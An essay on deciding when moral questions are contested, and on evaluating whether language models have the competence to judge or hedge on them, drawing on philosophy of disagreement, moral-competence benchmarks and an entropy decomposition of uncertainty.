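Under the political criterion, a moral question is settled if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal liberty and toleration, determine the answer, and controversial if they don't. The idea owes much to Rawls's view that citizens should not use state power to repress reasonable doctrines, which applies to teachers in state schools because they exercise some of that power. The criterion easily settles slavery and votes for women. But public values mostly concern how citizens treat one another, so the criterion, like OpenAI's exception for violations of human rights, does not cover cruelty to animals or a broken promise to a dying friend. A follower of Rawls can fairly reply that public reason was meant only for basic political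 questions, but then the criterion cannot sort moral questions in general. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, rejects the restriction to public values even for schools. He argues that the considerations behind it favour teaching whatever is known and important, and that its defenders must either accept absurd consequences or undermine their own position to avoid them.

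Dearden proposed the epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason. Hand defended it in a 2008 article. He had earlier applied it in *Should We Teach Homosexuality as a Controversial Issue*, where he concluded that teachers should not present the moral status of homosexual acts as controversial, because the moral objections are rationally indefensible. Tillson restates the criterion in terms of knowledge, so that teachers should teach a claim as true if it is known to be true, correct it if known to be false, and present it as possibly true if it is unproven but a live option.

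The obvious objection is that people also disagree about what is contrary to reason. A believer may regard an argument from scripture as perfectly rational, while an atheist regards it as no argument at all. *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) uses religious beliefs to test Hand's case, and *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014) continues the dispute over whether the criterion should be the only one. A defender can answer that somebody has to judge the reasons, because the alternative is to go by how many people hold a view or by what institutions say. Teachers are professionally accountable for the choice either way.

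Warnick and Smith find the epistemic criterion too simple and want to allow something between persuasion and neutrality. Hand replies, according to Tillson, that a teacher either intends to persuade or does not. Tillson objects that two teachers could then behave identically and only one be at fault. This problem is worse with a language model, because testers see its words and can only guess at anything like an intention. Tillson also rejects Hand's two main arguments for the criterion, but keeps it for "momentous" claims, those on which a false belief does serious harm. Hand still defends the criterion, and answers one worry raised by its critics in *Revisited* (2026).

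The epistemic criterion is the best of the three for sorting moral questions, because we can only show that a popular dispute or consensus is baseless by judging the reasons. Opinion counts and public values are still useful as evidence. Dearden also made the criterion relative to its time, since he used "reason" to mean the public knowledge and critical standards that people have developed so far. A question can therefore be controversial in one century and settled in the next.

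### Disagreement between equals

Calling a view contrary to reason is awkward when intelligent people hold it. Philosophers study the simplest case, a disagreement between epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who often split restaurant bills in their heads and have been right equally often. One evening, one friend calculates that each share is $43 and the other gets $45. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely.

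He argues for something similar in cases that depend more on judgment than arithmetic. Two doctors study the same patient, and one thinks a theory of the illness is 65 percent likely to be true while the other thinks it is 35 percent likely. If the theory is right, the best treatment is excruciatingly painful. The first doctor cannot justify ordering the treatment just because 65 is her own figure if she admits that her colleague's is equally well supported. Adam Elga defends a version of this conciliatory view called equal weight, on which two peers who start at 80 and 20 percent should normally both move to 50.

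Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports 20 percent confidence in a claim. One peer reads it correctly and the other misreads it, yet both have to move by the same amount. The equal weight view can also make a baseless conclusion reasonable. If the evidence supports 30 percent and two peers misread it as supporting 70 and 90, the view makes 80 percent reasonable for both. Kelly argues that the rule takes account of people's general competence but ignores how well they judged the evidence on this occasion.

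Kelly belongs roughly to the steadfast camp, which allows people to keep their views when a peer disagrees, but his position is more moderate. He describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof and then hears from every colleague that it is unsound. She should become less confident because her total evidence now includes their verdicts as well as the proof.

The mathematician's colleagues deserve weight partly because she asked them separately. Agreement among language models that learned from similar text deserves less.

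Some philosophers also hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence in a claim. If they are right, two people who share all their evidence and still disagree cannot both have reasoned perfectly. Kelly thinks they are wrong. Reasonable disagreement is possible in either case if it requires only competent reasoning, not perfect reasoning, because competent people make mistakes that nobody has yet identified.

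Equal weight may require fewer people to suspend judgment on moral controversies than it seems to, because the sceptical argument in *Disagreement* (2012) applies only to people who acknowledge each other as peers. Elga argues that this is rare in ethics. Two friends who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about whether humans have souls and how important rights are. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of these related questions, so neither regards the other as a peer on abortion.

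This may help people avoid scepticism, but it makes it harder to tell which moral questions are reasonably contested. If people rate each other's moral judgment by how far they agree, they will find it easy to dismiss dissent, and too many questions will look settled in their own favour.

### Can anyone identify a moral expert?

The philosopher Sarah McGrath doubts that laypeople can rely on experts in ethics as they can in medicine. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) sets out her argument. In her view, we have no independent and uncontroversial way to check who gets moral questions right, the way we can check a forecast by seeing whether it rains. Moral philosophers have also failed to converge after long study. So moral experts may exist, but we cannot tell who they are, and on hotly disputed questions we have no more reason to suspect error in our opponents than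 in ourselves.

King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replied that the key premise lacks adequate support and is probably false. McGrath conceded that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over that of opponents with money in the slave trade. This concession matters because anyone can detect a financial interest without first deciding whether slavery is wrong.

Sherman looks for other advantages of this kind and proposes three conditions for claiming one: most people with an opinion on the matter agree that it is an advantage, opponents would probably have to admit this if they thought about it, and some plausible explanation accounts for why they haven't noticed that they lack it. Willingness to consider that one might be wrong meets these conditions, since even dogmatic people think that dogmatism leads others astray. Having heard moving sermons does not, because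 opponents would call it indoctrination. Training in ethics is a doubtful case. McGrath suggests that being raised by virtuous people might prepare someone just as well as courses on the arguments.

Hospitals consult ethicists anyway. In *Moral Experts, Deference & Disagreement*, Matheson, McElreath and Nobis (2018) ask how a non-expert could identify a moral expert and what to do when experts disagree. A tester can consult ethicists without answering these questions, because ethicists know which arguments exist and which replies have failed, even if their verdicts deserve no special trust.

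### A procedure for sorting questions

The first step is to split the question into parts. "Should people be free to sell a kidney?" includes factual questions, such as what happens to sellers' health, and questions of value, such as how much their consent counts if they are desperate for money. Other moral questions include a part that a statute or professional code answers. Each part needs to be judged separately, because a dispute about values does not make the facts contested.

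The next step is to ask who disagrees and why. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog describes Emily Robertson's distinction between disputes that divide experts from much of the public and disputes among experts alone. When experts agree on a factual part of the question and the public does not, the likely explanation is that the public lacks information. Experts are harder to identify on questions of value, so it is better to examine the best-informed people on each side than the average supporter. Sherman points out that most people on the right side of a question may also be confused or biased, so what matters is which view predominates among people who are neither. His three conditions are a useful check before discounting anyone, and the tester should apply them to both sides.

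The tester then asks whether the disagreement would survive better information. Answering takes some imagination, but evidence can help. Sherman wonders whether some people oppose physician-assisted suicide because the thought of their own death makes them uncomfortable. If so, people who have to face death should approve of the practice more often, other things being equal, and opposition should fade where it becomes common. He treats this as a hypothesis to test and would not yet support a constitutional right to assisted suicide based on it.

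Finally, the tester records the verdict, their confidence in it, the main reasons and the date. "Contested, 90 percent" means that the tester is 90 percent confident that the question is contested. It does not mean that 90 percent of people disagree, or that either answer is 90 percent likely to be right.

### Three worked examples

The criteria sort each of the following questions differently.

| Question | Behavioural | Political | Epistemic |
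|---|---|---|---|
| Should the law allow same-sex marriage? | Contested | Settled | Probably settled |
| Would it be wrong to clone a person if it were safe? | Settled, if a large majority is enough | Contested | Probably contested |
| Is it wrong to buy meat from factory farms? | Contested | Contested | Unclear |

Same-sex marriage raises factual questions about its effects on children and on other marriages, and a question of value about equal treatment. Sherman thought in 2014 that a significant majority of the world's people were morally opposed to it. He attributes much of the opposition to poor information, to confusing the unfamiliar with the wrong, and to an unwillingness to reconsider. He admits that he has no hard evidence for this, and that failing to notice defects in his own thinking is only weak evidence that he has none. He says he cannot accuse one opponent, the philosopher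 John Finnis, of these faults, but he believes that opponents are a small minority among people who avoid them. Someone who finds this persuasive might record the question as "settled, 80 percent". Much of the remaining doubt is about whether an objection from religious authority is within reason. This doubt matters less for the law than for whether same-sex relationships are morally wrong, because a believer can think them sinful and still support equal legal rights.

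The verdict would have been different in 1960. American psychiatrists still classified homosexuality as a disorder, and no country had tried same-sex marriage, so predictions about its effects were guesswork. On Dearden's account of reason, the question's status changed as public knowledge grew. Someone with a more timeless idea of reason could say the answer was always available, since Bentham set out basic arguments for accepting homosexuality more than 200 years ago. A change in opinion alone would not settle the matter, because moral fads spread too. Sherman suggests that we might be suspicious of a new moral view until it has lasted a few generations. On such questions, language models may reproduce the balance of an old debate because they learn from text written over many decades.

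The factual part is easier to settle for cloning. Cloning animals often fails or produces unhealthy young, so it would be wrong to try it on a person today, but the table's question assumes that this problem has been solved. In a 2014 Gallup poll that Sherman cites, a large majority of Americans considered human cloning wrong, though they may have had the danger in mind. Some people also imagine a clone as a copy of an adult, but it would be a baby with an older person's genes. Correcting these errors would not remove every objection. A parent who chose a child's genes to match someone else's might burden the child with expectations, and informed people could disagree about whether that outweighs the parent's freedom to reproduce. Sherman tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with cloning. "Contested, 75 percent" seems about right, despite the majority against cloning in the poll.

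The question about meat is the hardest. It depends partly on facts, including how much the animals suffer and whether one person's purchases change how many animals farmers raise. The main question of value is how much that suffering counts against human pleasure, custom and cost. Most people who defend buying the meat also enjoy eating it, which is a reason to discount their judgment, much as abolitionists discounted that of slave traders. But some defences don't obviously depend on appetite, such as the argument that a single purchase makes no difference. It is hard to say how much disagreement would remain if nobody liked the taste of meat. From an entry of "contested, 55 percent", a developer would know that an even-handed answer might create false balance and a firm one might claim too much certainty.

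### The sorter's own competence

Every step of this procedure requires the competence that is in doubt. A model that does not know about interpreters' codes will probably record the interpreter's question as "contested", and that entry will look the same as a correct one for euthanasia. The same can happen when a model overlooks a moral consideration rather than a fact. A conscientious Englishman in 1750 could have weighed the profits of the slave trade against the deaths of sailors and found the matter closely balanced, without ever considering the enslaved people on the ships.

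Incompetence can also cause the opposite error, in which a model classifies a contested question as settled because it too readily attributes disagreement with its view to bias or confusion. Asking the model how confident it is does not solve either problem, because its stated confidence won't reflect a decisive consideration it has overlooked.

A detailed record makes these errors easier to catch. Outsiders can check the factual parts, and a specialist may notice that the list of reasons is missing one, which is impossible if the model gives only the word "contested". Opinion data can also help, because collecting it takes less moral judgment than assessing reasons. If a model calls a question contested but nearly all well-informed people agree on the answer, someone should recheck the model's classification. The informed people could be wrong, but the model is at least as likely to have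 missed something they know.

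## Testing whether the system knows enough to answer

A model that calls the interpreter's question contested may not know about interpreters' codes. We can learn little about this from its general ability, even if the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, as Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues. It is more useful to split competence into abilities that can fail separately and test each one on the question at hand. Five matter most for hedging: knowing the relevant facts and norms, noticing which features of a case matter, noticing what information is missing, weighing the considerations, and stating opposing views in terms their holders accept.

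Few published tests check whether a system knows enough to answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked models for verdicts, 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, and only 3 tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. In nearly every study, the researchers had also done part of the model's work by writing a short, tidy case that contained little except the morally relevant details.

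### Marking without an answer key

Moral questions have no agreed answers, so a test of moral competence seems impossible to mark. Snoswell and colleagues raise this objection to most of the studies they reviewed. They argue that reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so a model that departs from the reference answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

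Pooling many people's answers doesn't reliably produce an answer key either. Suppose one assessor ranks lying worst, then stealing, then cowardice. Another ranks stealing worst, then cowardice, then lying. A third ranks cowardice worst, then lying, then stealing. Each assessor is consistent, but by two to one they judge lying worse than stealing, stealing worse than cowardice, and cowardice worse than lying, so the majority view is circular.

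Snoswell and colleagues reply that we expect other people to be reasonable, not to hold particular views on such questions. Reasonable people avoid clearly unacceptable verdicts, give adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. A tester can score much of this without deciding who is right. There is a correct answer to whether Nevada requires the court's permission, even if ethicists disagree about whether it should. A model that reaches opposite verdicts on two wordings of one case has made a mistake in at least one of them. If the tester changes an important fact, such as whether the judge has already given permission, the answer should change. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* takes a similar approach, measuring competence by structural conditions before anyone chooses which values a model should have.

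The reply has limits, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still biased, for example if it always blames the poorer party to a dispute. Testers also need some moral agreement before they can call a detail irrelevant. People will easily agree that the day of the week is irrelevant. But people who disagree about factory farming partly disagree about whether the victim's species matters, so a tester who treats species as irrelevant has taken a side.

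### Knowing the facts and norms

The simplest way to test a model's knowledge is to ask about the rules without posing the dilemma. For example, the tester can ask what Nevada's code for interpreters says about explaining a term, who must give permission, and whether the same person gives it when the interpreter is helping a legal-aid lawyer talk to a client. A model fails if it invents a rule or offers a principle that would fit almost any profession, such as "remain impartial". It helps to also ask about a code that doesn't exist, because a model that describes it was probably guessing about the real ones.

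Researchers usually worry that a model has seen the test questions in training. This matters less when testing knowledge of norms, since a model that has memorised Nevada's code does know its contents. It matters more for the other abilities, because a model can repeat somebody else's analysis of a famous dilemma without being able to analyse a new one.

A model may also know a consideration but leave it out of its answer. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar found that the frontier models' marking schemes captured 83 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points, but their ordinary answers on the same dilemmas scored only 68 to 72 percent. The gap was wider for four small models, whose schemes scored 81 to 86 percent and whose answers scored 53 to 58 percent. So if a hedged answer omits something important, the tester should ask the model to list everything a good answer would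 mention before concluding that the model doesn't know it.

These lists are a lenient test, though. A model with only 3 billion parameters captured 81 percent of the points, 8 percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that most of the points come from the usual considerations, but the interpreter's question depends on an unusual one.

### Noticing which features matter

A model can know the interpreters' code and still not notice that the person asking is an interpreter on duty. To check for this, a tester can write a long account of the interpreter's day that mentions her job only briefly, among details such as her worry about missing a bus, the heat in the courtroom, the lawyer's impatience and the witness's tears. The tester then asks the model to list the features that matter. The model fails if it writes at length about the tears but never mentions that the person asking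 is the court's interpreter.

Kilov and colleagues built their 2025 study around this difference between tidy and untidy cases. In one experiment, six models and a group of laypeople answered the same questions about 12 cases from published research, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. The researchers put the results on a scale where 0 means level with the laypeople. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant features, so an assessor would prefer its answer to a layperson's about 58 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14.

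In the other experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant ones. 586 assessors compared the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to −0.35, meaning an assessor would prefer the layperson's answer about 59 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did worse than the laypeople, while GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3 and professional philosophers were about level with them. The differences are modest, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each case. Some assessors may also have been judging style.

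The same group later got a more optimistic result with newer models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They generated 1,000 short cases and made noisy versions by adding irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an old chat history. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each version. The researchers then measured how similar the lists were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A model's lists for the clean and noisy versions of a case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for its lists for unrelated cases. A model with half a billion parameters fell to about the level of unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

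This method needs no answer key, but it compares a model only with itself. The researchers acknowledge that a model would get a perfect score if it answered "autonomy, harm and fairness" to every case. The score may also be too coarse for the interpreter's case. If a model listed ten features in the clean version and nine of them in the noisy one, the lists would look very similar even if the missing feature was her job. A model can also overlook the same feature both times, so the newer result doesn't contradict the older one.

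A model that identifies the right features may still change its verdict. The unrelated stories came from work by Shaw and colleagues. Zhu and Lazar report that this work found incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent. If both results hold for the same model, it identifies much the same considerations with or without the story but weighs them differently.

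### Noticing what is missing

A tester can take a case that contains everything needed for an answer, remove one decisive fact, and see whether the model asks for it. The interpreter's original question doesn't say where she works. The model should either ask which state she is in, or tell her to get permission before explaining anything and to check her own court's code for the details. Once she says "Nevada", the model should stop asking and answer. It fails if it confidently states a local rule without knowing where she works. It also fails if it says "more context would help" both before and after she supplies the context, because the remark then doesn't depend on whether anything is missing.

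In the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, the models did fairly well at naming further information that would matter. On the published cases, four of the six models were better at this than laypeople, and none was worse. On the new cases, only Gemini 1.5 Flash was still better than laypeople. But the researchers had asked every model for this information. A model that can name it when asked may not do so unprompted, and users rarely ask.

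The format of a test can also hide the ability. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models withheld a verdict in 0.2 and 2 percent of cases under two prompts that asked for a labelled verdict, and in 21 percent when they received the story without instructions. The 21 percent includes replies that only gave advice, so it doesn't show how often models asked for more information. Still, someone who wants to know why a system hedges should ask questions the way its users do, because a multiple-choice test may remove the hedging.

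### Weighing the considerations

A model may find the right considerations but weigh them differently from one moment to the next. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested for this without assuming that any particular weights are correct. They showed five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongs and asked which was worse. The wrongs were of seven kinds, including physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. If it doesn't, no ranking fits its choices, and it can't have made them by comparing how bad the wrongs are.

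Each model judged 12 sets of pairs, one for each order of the two descriptions at six levels of severity, for a total of 60 sets across all models. In 36 sets, the choices the model was more likely to make fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets did so when every choice had to have at least 90 percent probability. Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results stayed the same at only three of the six levels.

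Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, four of the five models showed a neat ranking much like most people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual rankings. A tester should therefore look at the separate answers before averaging them. The study probably understates what models can do when they reason before answering, because the researchers took each choice from the first fragment of the model's response.

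In the interpreter's case, the tester could ask whether it is worse to leave a witness confused or to add words to her testimony, then ask again with the options swapped. A model that picks whichever option comes first has no stable view of the trade-off, so it hasn't worked out whether the considerations are finely balanced, even if it tells the user they are.

Asking a model about its general values is a poor substitute for testing it on particular cases. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an earlier study in which the general values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed explained 1 to 10 percent of the variation in their judgments of particular cases, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people.

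*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasoning itself. Fifty-three experts wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas and gave each a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for something essential. A language model then checks which criteria a response meets. The researchers tested 14 models on half of the dilemmas, scoring the reasoning that the models produce before their final answers. On average, this reasoning satisfied 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harm, 53 percent of those about identifying considerations, and 48 percent of those about integrating the considerations logically. (These averages come from the results for each model; the paper's text gives 77.5 percent for avoiding harm and 41.5 percent for logic.)

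Claude Opus 4.1 identified considerations as well as the average model, but satisfied only 32 percent of the criteria for a helpful outcome, against an average of 50 percent. Chiu and colleagues found that its reasoning often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. A reader might attribute such an answer to ignorance, when the model had identified most of the considerations that other models did but had not used them.

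It is hard to say how low these scores are, because high-quality reasoning that experts wrote about 30 of the dilemmas scored only 0.53 out of 1. Other experts argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55, which is good evidence that the criteria don't favour one verdict. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 percent of the criteria were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. Rewriting them raised the average score of 13 models from 71 to 89 percent. Some of that gain may come from lenient wording, since two of the models had proposed and reviewed the rewrites. But the experts' scores suggest that the original criteria were strict.

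### Stating opposing views

People who don't understand a view tend to describe it in a way its holders would reject. The same failure is easy to miss in a model because it writes fluently about everything. A tester can ask the model for the best case for each side, mix its versions with ones written by real supporters, and ask people who hold each view which ones are genuine. The model fails if they can easily pick out its version, or if they complain that nobody on their side argues like that.

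Suppose the tester asks why anyone would forbid an interpreter to help a confused witness. A weak answer is that courts care more about procedure than about people. A defender of the rule would say that the court needs to know the witness is confused so that the lawyer can rephrase the question. The defender would add that if the interpreter explains a term wrongly, perhaps nobody else in the room could tell. Someone who read only the weak answer might think the rule was bureaucracy that a kind person should ignore.

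In a related test, Chiu and colleagues gave models 150 dilemmas and had them reason within one of five moral theories. The models averaged 66 percent on Kant's ethics of duty and 65 percent on Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce. They did worse on Aristotle's virtue ethics, at 58 percent, and on Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from what self-interested people would agree to, at 57 percent. Individual models differed much more, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 28 percent on virtue ethics and Qwen3-235B scoring 75 percent. If the weaker model surveyed several moral views, its answer could look even-handed while explaining one view properly and another hardly at all.

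Experts wrote the criteria for these theories, and most people who oppose euthanasia do not follow any of the five. So the results are only indirect evidence of whether a model can represent ordinary people who hold a view.

### Changing the words and changing the facts

A tester who doesn't know which ability is at fault can start by asking altered versions of the question. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* recommends varying both details that matter morally and details that don't. UAB Reporter (2026), in an article on the paper, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually acceptable as part of a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A verdict that changes with the wording alone points to incompetence, because the moral content is the same. If the verdict changes with a relevant fact, the model may be reasoning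 well. A verdict that stays the same even when relevant facts change is also a bad sign.

For the interpreter, the alterations might look like this.

| Change to the question | What a competent answer does |
|---|---|
| A colleague asks on her behalf | Stays the same |
| She mentions the weather | Stays the same |
| She adds "I'm sure this is fine" | Stays the same |
| The judge has already told her to explain the term | Changes: she may explain it |
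| The term has an exact equivalent in the witness's language | Changes: she uses the equivalent and adds nothing |
| She is interpreting for a legal-aid lawyer and a client | Changes: she asks the lawyer |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied this method to 2,939 Reddit stories. They produced nearly 30,000 altered versions and collected verdicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They also changed the instructions for a smaller sample.

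| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the model judged the same story again | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark that favours or blames the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| The explanation came before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or labels | 55.0% |

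Trivial edits changed the models' verdicts no more than asking the same question twice did, so the models passed that part of the test. The changes caused by moving the instructions are harder to excuse, because the position of the instructions has no bearing on who behaved badly. Even four models designed to reason at length changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the researchers varied the prompt format. These models are all older than GPT-5, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

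Other rows in the table are harder to interpret. Some of the added remarks were relevant facts, such as an admission that the narrator had reacted this way before. A change in point of view may also matter a little, since a story told by someone involved deserves more suspicion than a neutral report. The researchers also adapted the instructions to each point of view, which may have caused part of the shift. The 55 percent figure is probably too high, because another model had to infer verdicts from free-form replies, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66 percent of the time.

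Close questions are the hardest to interpret, because a tiny influence can reverse a nearly even verdict. Suppose a change of wording moves a model from 52 percent in favour of a verdict to 48 percent, which flips its answer. The same shift in log-odds would move a model that was 95 percent in favour to about 94 percent, leaving its answer unchanged even though both models are equally sensitive to the wording.

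The Reddit results fit this explanation. When a model had originally blamed the other person, alterations to the story changed its verdict only 9 percent of the time. When it had blamed nobody, the figure was 54 percent, and when it had blamed everybody, 51 percent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also asked each model to judge 200 unaltered stories 15 times and calculated how widely its verdicts spread. Their measure, normalised entropy, is

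−(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log 5,

where pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. It is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. Twelve answers one way and three another would score 0.31.

The correlation between this baseline inconsistency and how often alterations changed the verdict ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. (The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71.) The researchers' model predicted flips 15 to 25 percent of the time for a story with an entropy of 0.05, and 35 to 55 percent of the time for one with an entropy of 0.4. Inconsistency therefore helps predict flips, but correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 account for only about 5 to 24 percent of the variation.

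A model may be inconsistent because the question is close and a well-informed judge would hesitate too, or because it lacks something it needs and is guessing. Counting how often its answers flip can't separate these causes. Asking the model how confident it is can't either, because stated confidence is unreliable. Some evidence suggests that the stories cause part of the inconsistency. When one reasoning model stopped to re-examine its conclusion about a story, the others did so 85 percent of the time. But models trained on similar text may also share the same gaps, which could explain this overlap too.

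Adding a fact that ought to be decisive helps test whether a system knows enough to answer. In one story, a man tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and she felt judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. This could be a reasonable response to a close case, since the remark reveals a little about his attitude. To find out, a tester could add that she had asked him that morning to stop her from having caffeine, which should make it much easier for a competent model to excuse him. If the remark changes a model's verdict and her request does not, the model is probably reacting to his tone.

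## Measuring disagreement and ignorance separately

Altering the facts of a case tests a model on one question at a time. Someone checking thousands of questions would prefer a number for each. The model's probability for each answer isn't enough, because a model can assign 50 percent to "yes" both on euthanasia, where it has learned that people are divided, and on the interpreter's question, where it may have learned nothing about what interpreters think.

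The two cases differ in how sure the model should be of the 50 percent. If its data include dozens of surveys on euthanasia that came out about even, it should consider it very unlikely that 95 percent of adults would give the same answer. If its data include nothing about interpreters, it has no reason to consider it unlikely that 95 percent of them would give the same answer, whether yes or no. Statisticians represent this difference with a second layer of probability, over the possible shares of people who would say yes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns that it is not obvious how to measure the ignorance in such a belief. Entropy, for example, can be the same for a belief concentrated around an even split and one concentrated near the two extremes.

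### The decomposition

The standard method starts from the system's uncertainty about the next person's answer, and works out how much would remain if the system knew exactly how the whole group would answer. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, applies it to language models that grade text in place of human experts. Without its subscripts, the formula is

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p).

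For a yes-or-no question, the symbols mean the following.

- p is the share of the pool that would say yes. The pool is the group of people whose answers the system is trying to predict. The system can't observe p, so it has a belief about which values are likely.
- m is the average of p under that belief, and so the probability that the next person says yes.
- y is the next person's answer.
- H is entropy in bits: H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). It is 1 for an even split, 0.72 for 80/20 and 0 for unanimity.
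- E means the average over the system's belief about p.
- I(y; p) is the mutual information between the next answer and the pool, which is how much of the uncertainty about that answer would disappear if the system learned p.

So H(m) is the total uncertainty, E[H(p)] is the disagreement the system expects to find in the pool, and I(y; p) is its ignorance of where the pool stands. For example, suppose the system thinks the pool is equally likely to be 90 percent in favour or 90 percent against. Its prediction is 50 percent, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. Either pool would have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected disagreement is 0.47 and the other 0.53 is ignorance.

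Real beliefs cover more than two possibilities. The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to represent them, where a and b work roughly like the numbers of yes and no answers already seen. The three beliefs below all predict 50/50, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit.

| Belief | Meaning | Disagreement | Ignorance | Prediction after one "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(50, 50) | The pool is split about evenly | 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.5% |
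| Beta(1, 1) | Every share is equally likely | 0.72 | 0.28 | 67% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | The pool is nearly unanimous, but the system doesn't know which way | 0.19 | 0.81 | 92% |

When a and b are the same whole number, the disagreement is the sum of 1/(a + 1), 1/(a + 2) and so on up to 1/(2a), divided by 0.693 to convert it to bits. For Beta(1, 1), the sum has one term, 1/2, which gives 0.72 bits. For Beta(50, 50), the sum runs from 1/51 to 1/100, which gives 0.99 bits.

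Beta(50, 50) suits euthanasia, because the system has learned that people are divided and one more answer barely changes its prediction. Beta(0.1, 0.1) suits the interpreter's question, if the system has learned that professions usually have a rule about such things but hasn't learned this one. Practising interpreters will mostly agree, so a single answer moves the prediction from 50 to 92 percent. The question is settled but the system can't answer it, and the formula correctly assigns most of the uncertainty to ignorance.

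Beta(1, 1) is more awkward because statisticians often use it to represent having no idea, yet the formula attributes nearly three quarters of its uncertainty to disagreement. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider this a serious fault. They also object that the ignorance term reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the system is certain that the pool is unanimous but doesn't know which way, even though such a system knows something. They conclude that the term measures conflict between the possibilities more than lack of knowledge.

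Conflict may be the more useful thing to measure when deciding whether to look something up, because someone who knows that a rule exists can expect to learn a lot from finding it. But the objection does show that a tester who reported the 0.72 as a finding that people disagree would be mistaking the system's ignorance for disagreement. The 0.72 is an average over every pool that the system considers possible, from unanimous to evenly divided, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The tester should therefore also check how much evidence lies behind the belief. The sum a + b is a rough guide, and it is 100 for the first belief in the table but only 2 for the second.

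### Getting a belief out of a language model

A language model doesn't produce a Beta distribution when it answers a question, so Lail constructs one by prompting the model to predict how the pool would answer, then estimating how many human answers would be as informative as that prediction. Lail calls this estimate trust and gets it from a regression on answers people have already given. The regression can use how similar the question is to ones people have answered, how much the prediction varies with the prompt, and the model's stated confidence.

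Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of court interpreters would say "ask permission first", and we give that prediction the weight of five answers. The starting belief is Beta(3, 2), with 0.84 bits of disagreement and 0.13 bits of ignorance. Ten interpreters then answer, nine for asking and one against. Adding their answers to the starting numbers gives Beta(12, 3), which predicts 80 percent, with 0.68 bits of disagreement and 0.05 bits of ignorance. The estimate of disagreement also fell, because the first estimate was partly a guess made before any of the interpreters had answered.

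Lail first tested the method on dice, because a researcher can set their odds. A die with nearly even odds represents a divided pool, and a heavily loaded die represents a pool that mostly agrees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice. The descriptions ranged from giving no information about a die's bias to hinting strongly at it. The model predicted how 100 rolls of each die would turn out and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Lail then revealed up to ten rolls per die, which stood in for the pool's answers.

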